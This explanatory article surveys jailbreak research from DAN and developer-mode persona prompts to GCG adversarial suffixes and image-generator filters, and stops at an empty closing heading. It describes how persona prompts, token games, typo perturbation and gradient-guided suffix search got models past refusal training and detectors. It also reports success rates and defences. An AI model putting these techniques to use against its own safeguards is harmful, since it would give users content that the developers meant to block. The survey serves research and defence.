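# Jailbreaks from persona prompts to attacks on image generators

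## What a jailbreak is and how chatbots and image generators are guarded

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI system produce content its safeguards are meant to block. It can get a chatbot to give instructions it should have declined to give, or an image generator to draw something its developer forbids. Jailbreaks spread quickly on social media after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, as Liu, Cui and colleagues note in their survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024). Many of the early ones were persona prompts, which tell a chat model to play a character who doesn't have to follow the model's rules.

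Liu and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for an input x that does the following:

maximise S_harm(M(x)), subject to S_tox(x) < ε

Here M is the model, S_harm measures how harmful its output is, S_tox measures how harmful the input looks, and ε is the level at which a filter would react. A jailbreak has to get past the filter and still make the model produce harmful output. An openly harmful request fails because the filter stops it, and a request that is too mild fails because the model returns something harmless.

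The attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out. Prompt injection instead overrides trusted instructions by placing untrusted text among them, for example through a web page that an AI agent reads. *SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal (obtaining forbidden content) and its target (the model's safety training), and an injection by its mechanism. Under these definitions, tricking a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak.

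### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Refusal training then teaches it to turn down certain requests, usually in two phases, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with the answers the model should give, including refusals, and adjusts the model's parameters (its "weights") to make such answers likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

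Both phases shift the probabilities of the model's answers, but neither reliably removes what the model picked up from its original text. Because a chatbot normally draws each word at random from a weighted list, it may answer a request that it refused before. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, by sending it 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, none counted as a success under any of their three scoring methods. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests got at least one answer that counted as harmful under the most demanding method. Some of the answers were incoherent, and the model is old and small, so the 50% is no guide to how often a 2026 chatbot would fail. But any model that samples its answers can in principle give a different one next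 time, however small the chance.

### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E series became known using a design called a diffusion model. When a user types "a red bicycle against a brick wall", a component called the text encoder converts the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The generator then starts from an image of random noise, like television static. At each step, a network uses the embedding to estimate how much of the current image is noise and removes some of it. Rough shapes appear first, then details, until the picture shows a bicycle. The network learns to do this from many real images to which its developer has gradually added noise, as heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* explains.

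Some newer image generators are built into a chat model. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default with image generation that sits "natively, deep in the architecture" of its chat model GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). heise online describes the picture as appearing in rough form first, then gaining detail line by line from the top. In such a system one model can both process the whole conversation and generate the image, so there may be no separate text encoder that receives only the prompt.

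### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Embeddings matter for safeguards as well as for drawing, because they let a computer compare meanings. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers or more. Each one defines an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b:

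cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line, which multiplies the lengths of the arrows, makes the fraction depend only on direction. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles, no relation) to −1 (opposite directions).

In a made-up example with two numbers per embedding, "puppy" is (3, 4), "young dog" is (4, 3) and "tax form" is (4, −3). As arrows, all three have length 5. The similarity between "puppy" and "young dog" is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96. For "puppy" and "tax form", it is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.

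If a developer wanted to ban puppies, a list of forbidden words would stop "puppy" but miss "young dog". A filter that blocks everything with a similarity to "puppy" above 0.9 would stop both. No threshold is safe, because a lower one blocks innocent requests about wolves, while a higher one lets through slightly more distant descriptions that still make the generator draw a puppy. Some encoders, most famously OpenAI's CLIP, place pictures and texts in the same space, so a filter can compare a finished image directly with a forbidden idea.

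### Where the safeguards sit

A developer can remove violent or sexual images from the training data before building a model, which leaves the model less to draw them from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists such filtering among the measures for the image generator it launched in September 2026. If a problem turns up after training, fixing the data means retraining the model. Retraining Stable Diffusion on cleaned data would take more than 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), and would still not guarantee that every problematic output disappeared.

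Altering the weights of a finished model takes less compute than retraining it. Concept erasure does this so that the model no longer draws a given thing, such as a particular celebrity. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) objects that most methods specify the thing to erase with a keyword, although people describe the same subject in many ways. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly objects that both these methods and those that steer generation without changing the weights reduce a complicated notion of harm to one text embedding.

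The remaining safeguards are outside the model. Companies do not publish exactly how theirs are arranged, so *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sketches a typical arrangement. A prompt filter checks the user's text before generation starts. Fixed rules and keywords first catch explicit violations, then a classifier that works on embeddings looks for harmful meaning in milder words. After generation, an output filter checks the picture before the user sees it. Its advantage is that it judges the picture itself, however the prompt was worded.

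A product such as ChatGPT can also put a chat model in front of the image model. The chat model is trained to refuse harmful requests, so it may decline to pass a request on. OpenAI (2025) measured what this adds, using thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get around the safeguards of GPT-4o's image generator. With prompt and output blocking alone, 4.5% of results broke the rules. Adding the chat model's refusals cut this to 2.9%, but the share of legitimate requests that the system wrongly refused rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. *SafeEditor* (2025) also criticizes prompt and output filters for refusing legitimate requests, and proposes editing unsafe pictures after generation instead of rejecting them.

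By Images 2.5, OpenAI had added more layers of checks. Language models check a request against policy before it reaches the image system. A separate model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and content rules, then checks all text and any uploaded picture, and finally the output. An attacker has to get past all of these models, but each makes some errors, and a request that gets past one may well get past another trained on similar data.

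### White-box and black-box attacks

The possible attacks depend on how much the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search for an input that works. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the responses. Liu and colleagues add a gray-box class for cases in between.

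ChatGPT users have only black-box access. They do not know for certain how the image generator works, so *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) proposed a classification method to investigate whether the last stage of GPT-4o's generator uses diffusion. With open-weight models, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters. The user controls the computer on which the safeguards run and can switch off an output filter, a weakness that *A Concept is More Than a Word* points out. Protection then has to come from the training data or the weights, but the user can retrain the weights too.

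An attacker can develop an input on an open-weight model, with full view of its internals, and then try it on a closed one. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore makes attacks harder, but it doesn't rule out attacks developed with white-box methods.

### Counting successes

Researchers measure how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield prohibited content. They define an attempt and a success differently from study to study, and these definitions can change the rate more than the choice of attack does.

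Suppose each image a generator produces has an independent 10% chance of breaking the rules. If an attempt is one image, the success rate is 10%. If an attempt is three images and one bad image is enough, the rate is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, because 0.9³ is the chance that all three are clean. Mustafa and colleagues count a prompt as successful if at least one of four images gets past the safeguards and shows restricted content, so the same generator would score 34.4% under their rule. In general, with a chance p per try and K tries, the rate is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

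Treating repeated tries as independent simplifies the calculation, but they may not be. A 10% average could also come from a generator that always fails on one prompt in ten and never on the rest, in which case the rate would stay at 10% however many times each prompt was tried. Readers need the results for each prompt to tell which case applies, and few jailbreak studies provide them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far the counting rule can mislead. They re-examined a 2023 comparison in which one attack on Meta's Llama 2 scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The Microsoft team also sent a smaller Llama 2 model plain requests,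 without any jailbreak, 50 times each under highly random sampling, and recorded at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the success credited to jailbreak methods may have come from repeated tries.

The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful, matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. A judge that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success recorded 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A stricter judge, a language model that scores refusals as zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are, recorded 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 final answers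 from one of the three models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The test was small, covered only open-weight models, and cannot establish the true rate without human labels for every answer, but it shows that the 96% figure should not be taken at face value.

Even a judge with a respectable record can distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the rate a study can expect to report is

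(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, each of which fails half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. If the judge's mistakes are mostly missed jailbreaks on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

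Success rates from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies use the same target, judge, number of tries and set of requests. The Microsoft team found that one widely used list of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a question about how adult websites run their paid subscriptions, which no provider's policy would sensibly forbid.

Companies' own figures also need careful reading. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models showed the user an unsafe picture in 1.09% of cases. But 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, and the safeguards blocked the other 21.9%. Excluding the prompts that ended in a harmless picture, the failure rate is 4.7%.

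## The "Do Anything Now" prompts on ChatGPT, 2022–2023

The best-known early persona prompt told ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022, to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the earliest copy in its collection to 8 January 2023, on a Reddit forum where people shared ChatGPT prompts. The collection starts in December 2022 but can't include every post, so DAN may be a little older. About a month later, variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on the chat platform Discord. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months.

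### How the prompt grew

The basic prompt told ChatGPT to play DAN and repeated, in several ways, that DAN did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. It also told ChatGPT to make up information it didn't have, so that it couldn't decline to answer by saying it didn't know. A successful jailbreak could therefore still produce invented facts.

Users then added a game in which DAN started with a stock of tokens, lost some for each refusal and earned some for each answer in character. Nothing happened to ChatGPT if the tokens ran out, but the scoring gave it one more instruction that it would break by refusing. The published success rates are for whole prompts, so they do not show how much the game contributed.

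In a separate family of prompts, which first appears in the collection on 8 February 2023, writers told ChatGPT that it had a "developer mode" in which the rules did not apply. They expected the model to have no record of this mode, and told it that this was because its training data ended in 2021. Shen and colleagues call the original DAN family "Basic" and the developer-mode family "Advanced". "Basic" prompts averaged 426 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models process), and "Advanced" prompts averaged 934. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer-mode prompt ranked first on 9 June 2023 in archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, a website where users voted on these prompts.

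Jailbreak prompts in general were about one and a half times as long as ordinary ones, and they were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Their writers seem to have responded to each update by adding text. There is little sign that the extra length helped, as Shen and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation (0.156) between length and success.

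Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, compared four versions of DAN. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2024 survey.) Each version got five tries at each of 40 forbidden questions, or 200 attempts in all. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200.

The researchers attribute these numbers to OpenAI noticing the older patterns and starting to block them, rather than to users getting better at writing jailbreaks. The results show how well each version still worked in the spring of 2023, so DAN 5.0 may have done much better when it was new.

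The same team tested 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, and all but two used some kind of pretence. Across all prompts and questions, 87.2% of attempts succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT, and 74.6% on the newer GPT-4. (The paper's text gives 87.2% as the GPT-4 figure, but its results table lists it under GPT-3.5 Turbo.) Both rates are inflated because two of the eight topics were political campaigning and government decisions, on which the models answered every question even without a jailbreak. Without those topics, the rates are 82.9% and 66.1%.

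### Why playing a role worked

Later researchers most often cite the explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes that refusal training fails in two ways, called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow the user's instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means doing badly at the other two.

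Wei and colleagues use DAN as an example. The prompt contains many instructions on how to play the character, and a refusal would violate most of them. It also asks for answers that open with the character's name. Because a chat model generates each token based on the ones before it, an answer that begins in DAN's voice is unlikely to continue with a corporate assistant's apology.

The researchers tested DAN's ingredients in other prompts, but did not check this by removing them from DAN itself. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from those OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. GPT-4 answered one of the plain requests, seven when told to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement, and two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. In another experiment, it answered eight requests when the prompt forbade the usual wording of refusals, and none when those rules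 were reversed to encourage apologies. The numbers are small, but in both experiments the effect depended on what the instruction said, not just on the presence of an extra instruction.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can understand requests that it never learned to refuse, because refusal training uses far fewer and narrower examples than the text the model first learned from. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests in this form and answered 11 of the 32. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here only because it was less capable and mostly failed to understand them. The researchers concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

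"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) attributes DAN to competing objectives, meaning that a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its safety training. Mismatched generalization, where safety training fails to carry over to inputs the model can still understand, may also help explain why new versions kept working after OpenAI blocked old ones. A model that has learned to refuse one wording of a trick won't necessarily refuse another.

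Both ideas remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude and described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for these failures were not well enough understood.

### What happened when a developer trained against role-play

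*Jailbroken* also tested four popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat, all similar to DAN. The most successful, a persona prompt called AIM, got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 31 of the 32 requests and GPT-4 to answer 24. A developer-mode prompt got answers to 25 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 17 from GPT-4. Another persona prompt got no answers from GPT-4, so assigning a role was not enough by itself.

Claude v1.3, which Anthropic released in April 2023, resisted nearly all of these role-play attacks. AIM failed on every request, including a second set of 317 on which it succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4. Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Wei and colleagues report a success rate of zero for all the role-play attacks on Claude, although their table shows that one developer-mode variant succeeded on 3 of the 32 requests.

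Claude refused even a harmless question when it came inside one of these role-play prompts. But a single prompt that combined several other techniques got answers to 27 of the 32 requests, and for every request, at least one of the 28 attacks worked. The second result is inflated because each request was tried with many attacks. The researchers also counted any on-topic answer as a success, however poor. Even so, the success of the single combined prompt shows that Anthropic had blocked one style of attack and left others open.

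*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this point to newer models, hypothesizing that techniques a model can resist individually may still work in combination because its safety training didn't cover the combination.

### A year of jailbreak prompts

In the largest study of prompts that people shared, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

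Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active one, on Discord, shared 36 prompts over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. From September 2023, websites where users publish and browse prompts supplied about three quarters of the new jailbreaks.

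The researchers compared the prompts' wording character by character and grouped similar ones to see which were variants of each other. This produced 131 clusters of prompts, or "communities". Only 11 contained nine or more prompts.

The total of 1,405 depends on users' own labels, which were loose. Piet and colleagues relabelled prompts from the dataset that Shen's team released. Of 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks, only about 900 were general-purpose prompts that a user could combine with any request. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get sexual content out of poorly guarded models. The size of the collection is therefore a poor measure of how many DAN-like prompts existed. The loose labelling matters less for the success rates, which come mainly from the 11 largest communities.

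For those tests, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 communities. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked every question five times with every prompt:

13 topics × 30 questions × 11 communities × 5 prompts × 5 repeats = 107,250 samples

An answer counted as a success only if it did what the question asked, rather than describing the subject in general terms. The team tested six models and also asked each the same questions without a jailbreak.

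| Model (developer) | No jailbreak | Mean of all 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |

GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the "forbidden" questions without a jailbreak, and the average jailbreak raised this by 27.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. The rate varied widely by topic. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying. Jailbreaks lowered this to 90%, partly because some personas interfered with the request. In one case, ChatGPT declined to write campaign emails because the character it was playing had a different purpose.

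Jailbreaks had a much larger effect on topics where GPT-3.5 had a working safeguard. On average, it answered about 9% of questions about illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations when asked plainly, and about 60% with a jailbreak. Dolly, by contrast, answered 86% of the questions without a jailbreak, which left little room for an attack to raise that rate.

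The most effective prompts are more worrying, since an attacker needs only one that works. Of the 55 prompts, 15 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, and five did so on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of those five had been online for over 240 days. Popularity was a poor predictor of success. In a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller communities, 16 also succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5.

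### OpenAI's November 2023 update

OpenAI's first attempts to fix this made little difference to the best prompts. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the 55 prompts fell only from 0.685 to 0.671, and the best prompt stayed above 0.99. In the 6 November version, the average dropped to 0.103 and the best prompt to 0.477. About 70.9% of the prompts then worked less than a tenth of the time.

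The new version answered 41.6% of the forbidden questions when they came without a jailbreak, almost the same share as before, so it had not become stricter in general. But it refused even harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when Shen and colleagues attached a blocked jailbreak prompt to them. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreak text itself, whatever the user asked.

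That safeguard depended on recognising variants of a prompt, and it did so poorly. The researchers added random typing errors, which take no skill to produce, to the most effective prompts. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 0.477 to 0.517, changing 5% raised it to 0.778, and changing 10% raised it to 0.857. Translating prompts into Chinese and back also raised the success rate, as did having a language model rephrase them. Most prompts needed fewer than ten rewrites to beat the original success rate.

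The 0.857 applies to the best prompts. Averaged over all prompts, the success rate was 0.388 with 5% typing errors and fell to 0.279 with 10%, perhaps because the extra errors made weaker prompts harder to follow. The update therefore made a typical copied prompt much less useful, even for someone willing to alter it. Three prompts from the smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time without alteration.

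Filters outside the model stopped only some jailbreaks. On the March version, OpenAI's own moderation tool, which classifies finished answers, lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks by 9 percentage points and that of the best prompt by 43. Together's tool lowered the average by 3 points and Nvidia's by 2. Filtering prompts by meaning is also difficult, because when Shen and colleagues compared embeddings, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts for games and stories. A filter that caught them would also block many of those ordinary prompts.

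Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They trained one on a month of prompts from 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed grew from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week largely solved this, even when the detector labelled the new prompts itself and nobody checked the labels. With false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the one that was never retrained. This defence is practical because a company can retrain a small detector far more often than a large chat model.

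This result probably overstates how well the detector would work in practice, though. The team estimated the daily mix of jailbreaks partly from votes on Jailbreak Chat, and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. Self-training also depends on gradual change, since a detector that misses an entirely new kind of attack will label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. For such cases the team built a second system, which takes the suspected jailbreak out of a prompt and tries it with ten other harmful requests. It missed more attacks overall (4.1%) but caught some new kinds that the retrained detector had missed.

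### Persona prompts on later models

The original "Basic" family stopped spreading in October 2023, but researchers kept using DAN as a standard test. *Objective Matters* (2026) includes it among five "low-effort" attacks used to check whether further training has weakened a model's safeguards, and *LJ-Bench* (2026) uses it in a benchmark of questions about crime.

Plain persona prompts can still work very well on open-weight models. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tried 70 known jailbreaks on 15 such models. AIM, the 2023 persona, was among the three most effective on average. The leading prompt had an average success rate of 73%. But as in Shen's study, the models often complied without any jailbreak, giving harmful answers to 44% of the requests.

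Success rates also varied widely between models. The prompt that averaged 73% succeeded only 6% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. But a program that learned by trial and error which of the collection's 70 jailbreaks to use succeeded against that model 49% of the time.

There is less evidence on closed models. Shukla and colleagues left them out of the main experiment because of the cost. In a small trial on xAI's Grok, their selection method succeeded 21% of the time, but results varied with the settings and the time of day. The trial used a mixture of jailbreaks, so its success rate can't be attributed to personas.

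Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, measured the effect of the persona alone on two OpenAI models from 2024. They started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, without the names. GPT-4o refused 99.2% of a standard set of harmful requests with no persona, and 93.7% with the most effective of the 35. The refusal rate of the smaller GPT-4o-mini fell further, from 98.7% to 47.5%. These descriptions were not written as jailbreaks, so DAN might have been more or less effective.

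The team then used an automated search to combine and rewrite the descriptions, keeping the ones that led to the fewest refusals. With the best result, GPT-4o refused only 0.8% of the requests. Yet the share of answers with harmful content rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%, because the model gave evasive answers instead of refusing. Counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success would have given a success rate of about 99%.

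These personas became more useful in combination with some other attacks. On GPT-4o, presenting the request within a persuasive scenario succeeded 54.6% of the time by itself and 71.2% with a persona added. The average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell slightly from 3.30 to 3.14, so the persona increased the number of harmful answers but not their severity. But on another set of requests, adding a persona to a different attack reduced its success rate from 43.1% to 40.7%.

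When Zhang and colleagues searched for personas that produced harmful answers, instead of ones that prevented refusals, success on GPT-4o-mini without any other attack rose from 28.8% to 45.1%. But adding such a persona to the persuasion method no longer helped. They suggest that a persona that only suppresses refusals leaves more for a second technique to exploit. This fits the idea of competing objectives, although they did not test the mechanism directly.

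For their main results, they also had more control than a DAN user, because they put the persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes before a conversation starts. Their initial descriptions worked less well as part of the user's message. Developers can also use the system prompt for defence. When the team added an instruction there not to adopt a bad persona easily, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 0.8% to 48.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 1.3% to 5.0%.

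## Attack strings found by algorithm, 2023

People improved persona prompts such as DAN by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search for attack strings in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves a harmful request unchanged and adds a string of characters after it that looks mostly like nonsense to a person but makes the model much more likely to answer.

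Researchers had attacked image classifiers in a similar way for about ten years, by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Text is harder to search. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the attack improves, but no token is only slightly different from "cat", so it has to replace the whole token. Earlier programs that searched for attack text had mostly failed against chat models with refusal training.

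### What the search tries to achieve

The search needs a number to improve. GCG uses the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. As with DAN's in-character openings, an answer that starts this way is likely to continue with the forbidden content. In symbols, the program looks for a string s that does the following:

minimise L(s) = −log p(y | r, s)

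Here r is the request, y is the agreeing opening, and p(y | r, s) is the probability that the model produces y when given r and s. It is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each calculated from everything before it. L is the loss, which falls as the opening becomes more likely.

Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The whole opening has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the loss is 4.6. If another string raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the opening has a probability of 0.504 and the loss falls to 0.69.

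Zou and colleagues considered aiming for a complete harmful answer instead. This would have tied the search to one wording when many would do, and the string would have suited only one request. If the search aims only for a first word of agreement, it may find a string that makes the model ignore the request and do something harmless. Restating the request in the opening keeps the model's answer on topic.

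### How gradients guide the choice of tokens

If a string has 10 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000, there are about 320,000 ways to change a single token. Testing them all would mean running the model 320,000 times for one improvement.

GCG uses gradients to find the changes worth testing. It represents each position in the string as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token in that position and a 0 for every other token. One calculation then gives the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of these numbers. If g_old is the gradient value for the current token and g_new is the value for a possible replacement, then

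estimated change in loss = g_new − g_old

A negative result suggests that the replacement would lower the loss. The estimate is rough because replacing a token is not a tiny change, so GCG takes a random sample of the most promising replacements, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new string.

To find a string that works for many requests, the program looks for replacements that reduce their total loss. It starts with one request and adds the next when the string works on all the current ones. It can also add up losses from several models, but it needs white-box access to each model it uses.

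### Success on open models

Zou and colleagues first used 25 harmful requests to find a single attack string and tested it on 100 new requests. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, and 84% with Meta's Llama 2-7B. They counted any reasonable attempt to carry out a request as a success.

An older method, AutoPrompt, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2. It works much like GCG, but before each round it picks one position in the string and considers replacements only there, while GCG compares replacements at every position. PEZ, which had bypassed the safeguards of the image generator Midjourney, reached 3% on Vicuna and 1% on Llama 2.

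When GCG searched for a separate string for each request, it succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna but only 56% with Llama 2. The single shared string did better on Llama 2, which suggests many of the individual searches failed even though a working string existed.

### Transfer to closed models

The researchers then used their strings in transfer attacks on closed models. They had developed two strings on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. They also joined the three into one long string. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that each closed model answered.

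| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of the four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

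The last row measures what an attacker with all four strings could do, not how well any one of them works. The PaLM 2 results are also more generous than the others, because the team generated eight answers to each prompt and counted the best, which allows up to 32 answers per request in the last row. (The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but its results table has 46.9% for GPT-4.)

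The strings worked much better than a plain instruction to begin by agreeing, although some contained readable fragments resembling such an instruction. The long string succeeded on 79.6% of requests with GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% with GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them to work. Rewording also had some success on other models, but the team did not test this systematically.

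### What transfer implies about shared weaknesses

A string that works on a model it was not designed for must exploit something the two models share. The strings may work on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers also transfer especially well when one model was trained on another's outputs. They had no open model trained on Claude's answers for a comparable test, so they warn against reading Claude 2's low rate as proof that it is safer. They also suspected that Claude's chat interface filtered prompts, which would have stopped some requests before they reached the model.

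Training on ChatGPT's output doesn't easily explain the results for PaLM 2 and Claude Instant 1. The researchers suggest that models trained on similar text may develop similar weaknesses. But a search can also exploit quirks of the models it runs on. As the researchers' search continued, the loss on the open models kept falling, while the attacks' success on the closed models rose and then declined.

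Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea of shared weaknesses on 20 open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and generated ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts on every model. To measure how alike two models are, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose internal representations were closest to it in each model, and then calculated

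similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another if the two models were similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

The team then made models more similar by training one model to imitate a second model's answers to harmless questions and to repeat its own refusals of harmful ones. In the clearest of three cases, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks, including strings the team had found with GCG, then transferred better in all three cases, even though the training data included none of the second model's answers to harmful requests.

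Angell and colleagues conclude that transferable jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in refusal training. The imitation experiment is better evidence for this than the correlation alone, but training on another model's answers changes more than the similarity score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers recommend classifiers separate from the chat model but did not test any.

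The Center for AI Safety, where Zou worked, blamed Meta's open release of Llama 2 in its AI Safety Newsletter for making these transfer attacks possible. The strings in the transfer tests were generated using Vicuna and Guanaco, which other developers had built on Meta's earlier LLaMA, but the Center's general point that open models make such attacks possible still holds.

### Filters for improbable text

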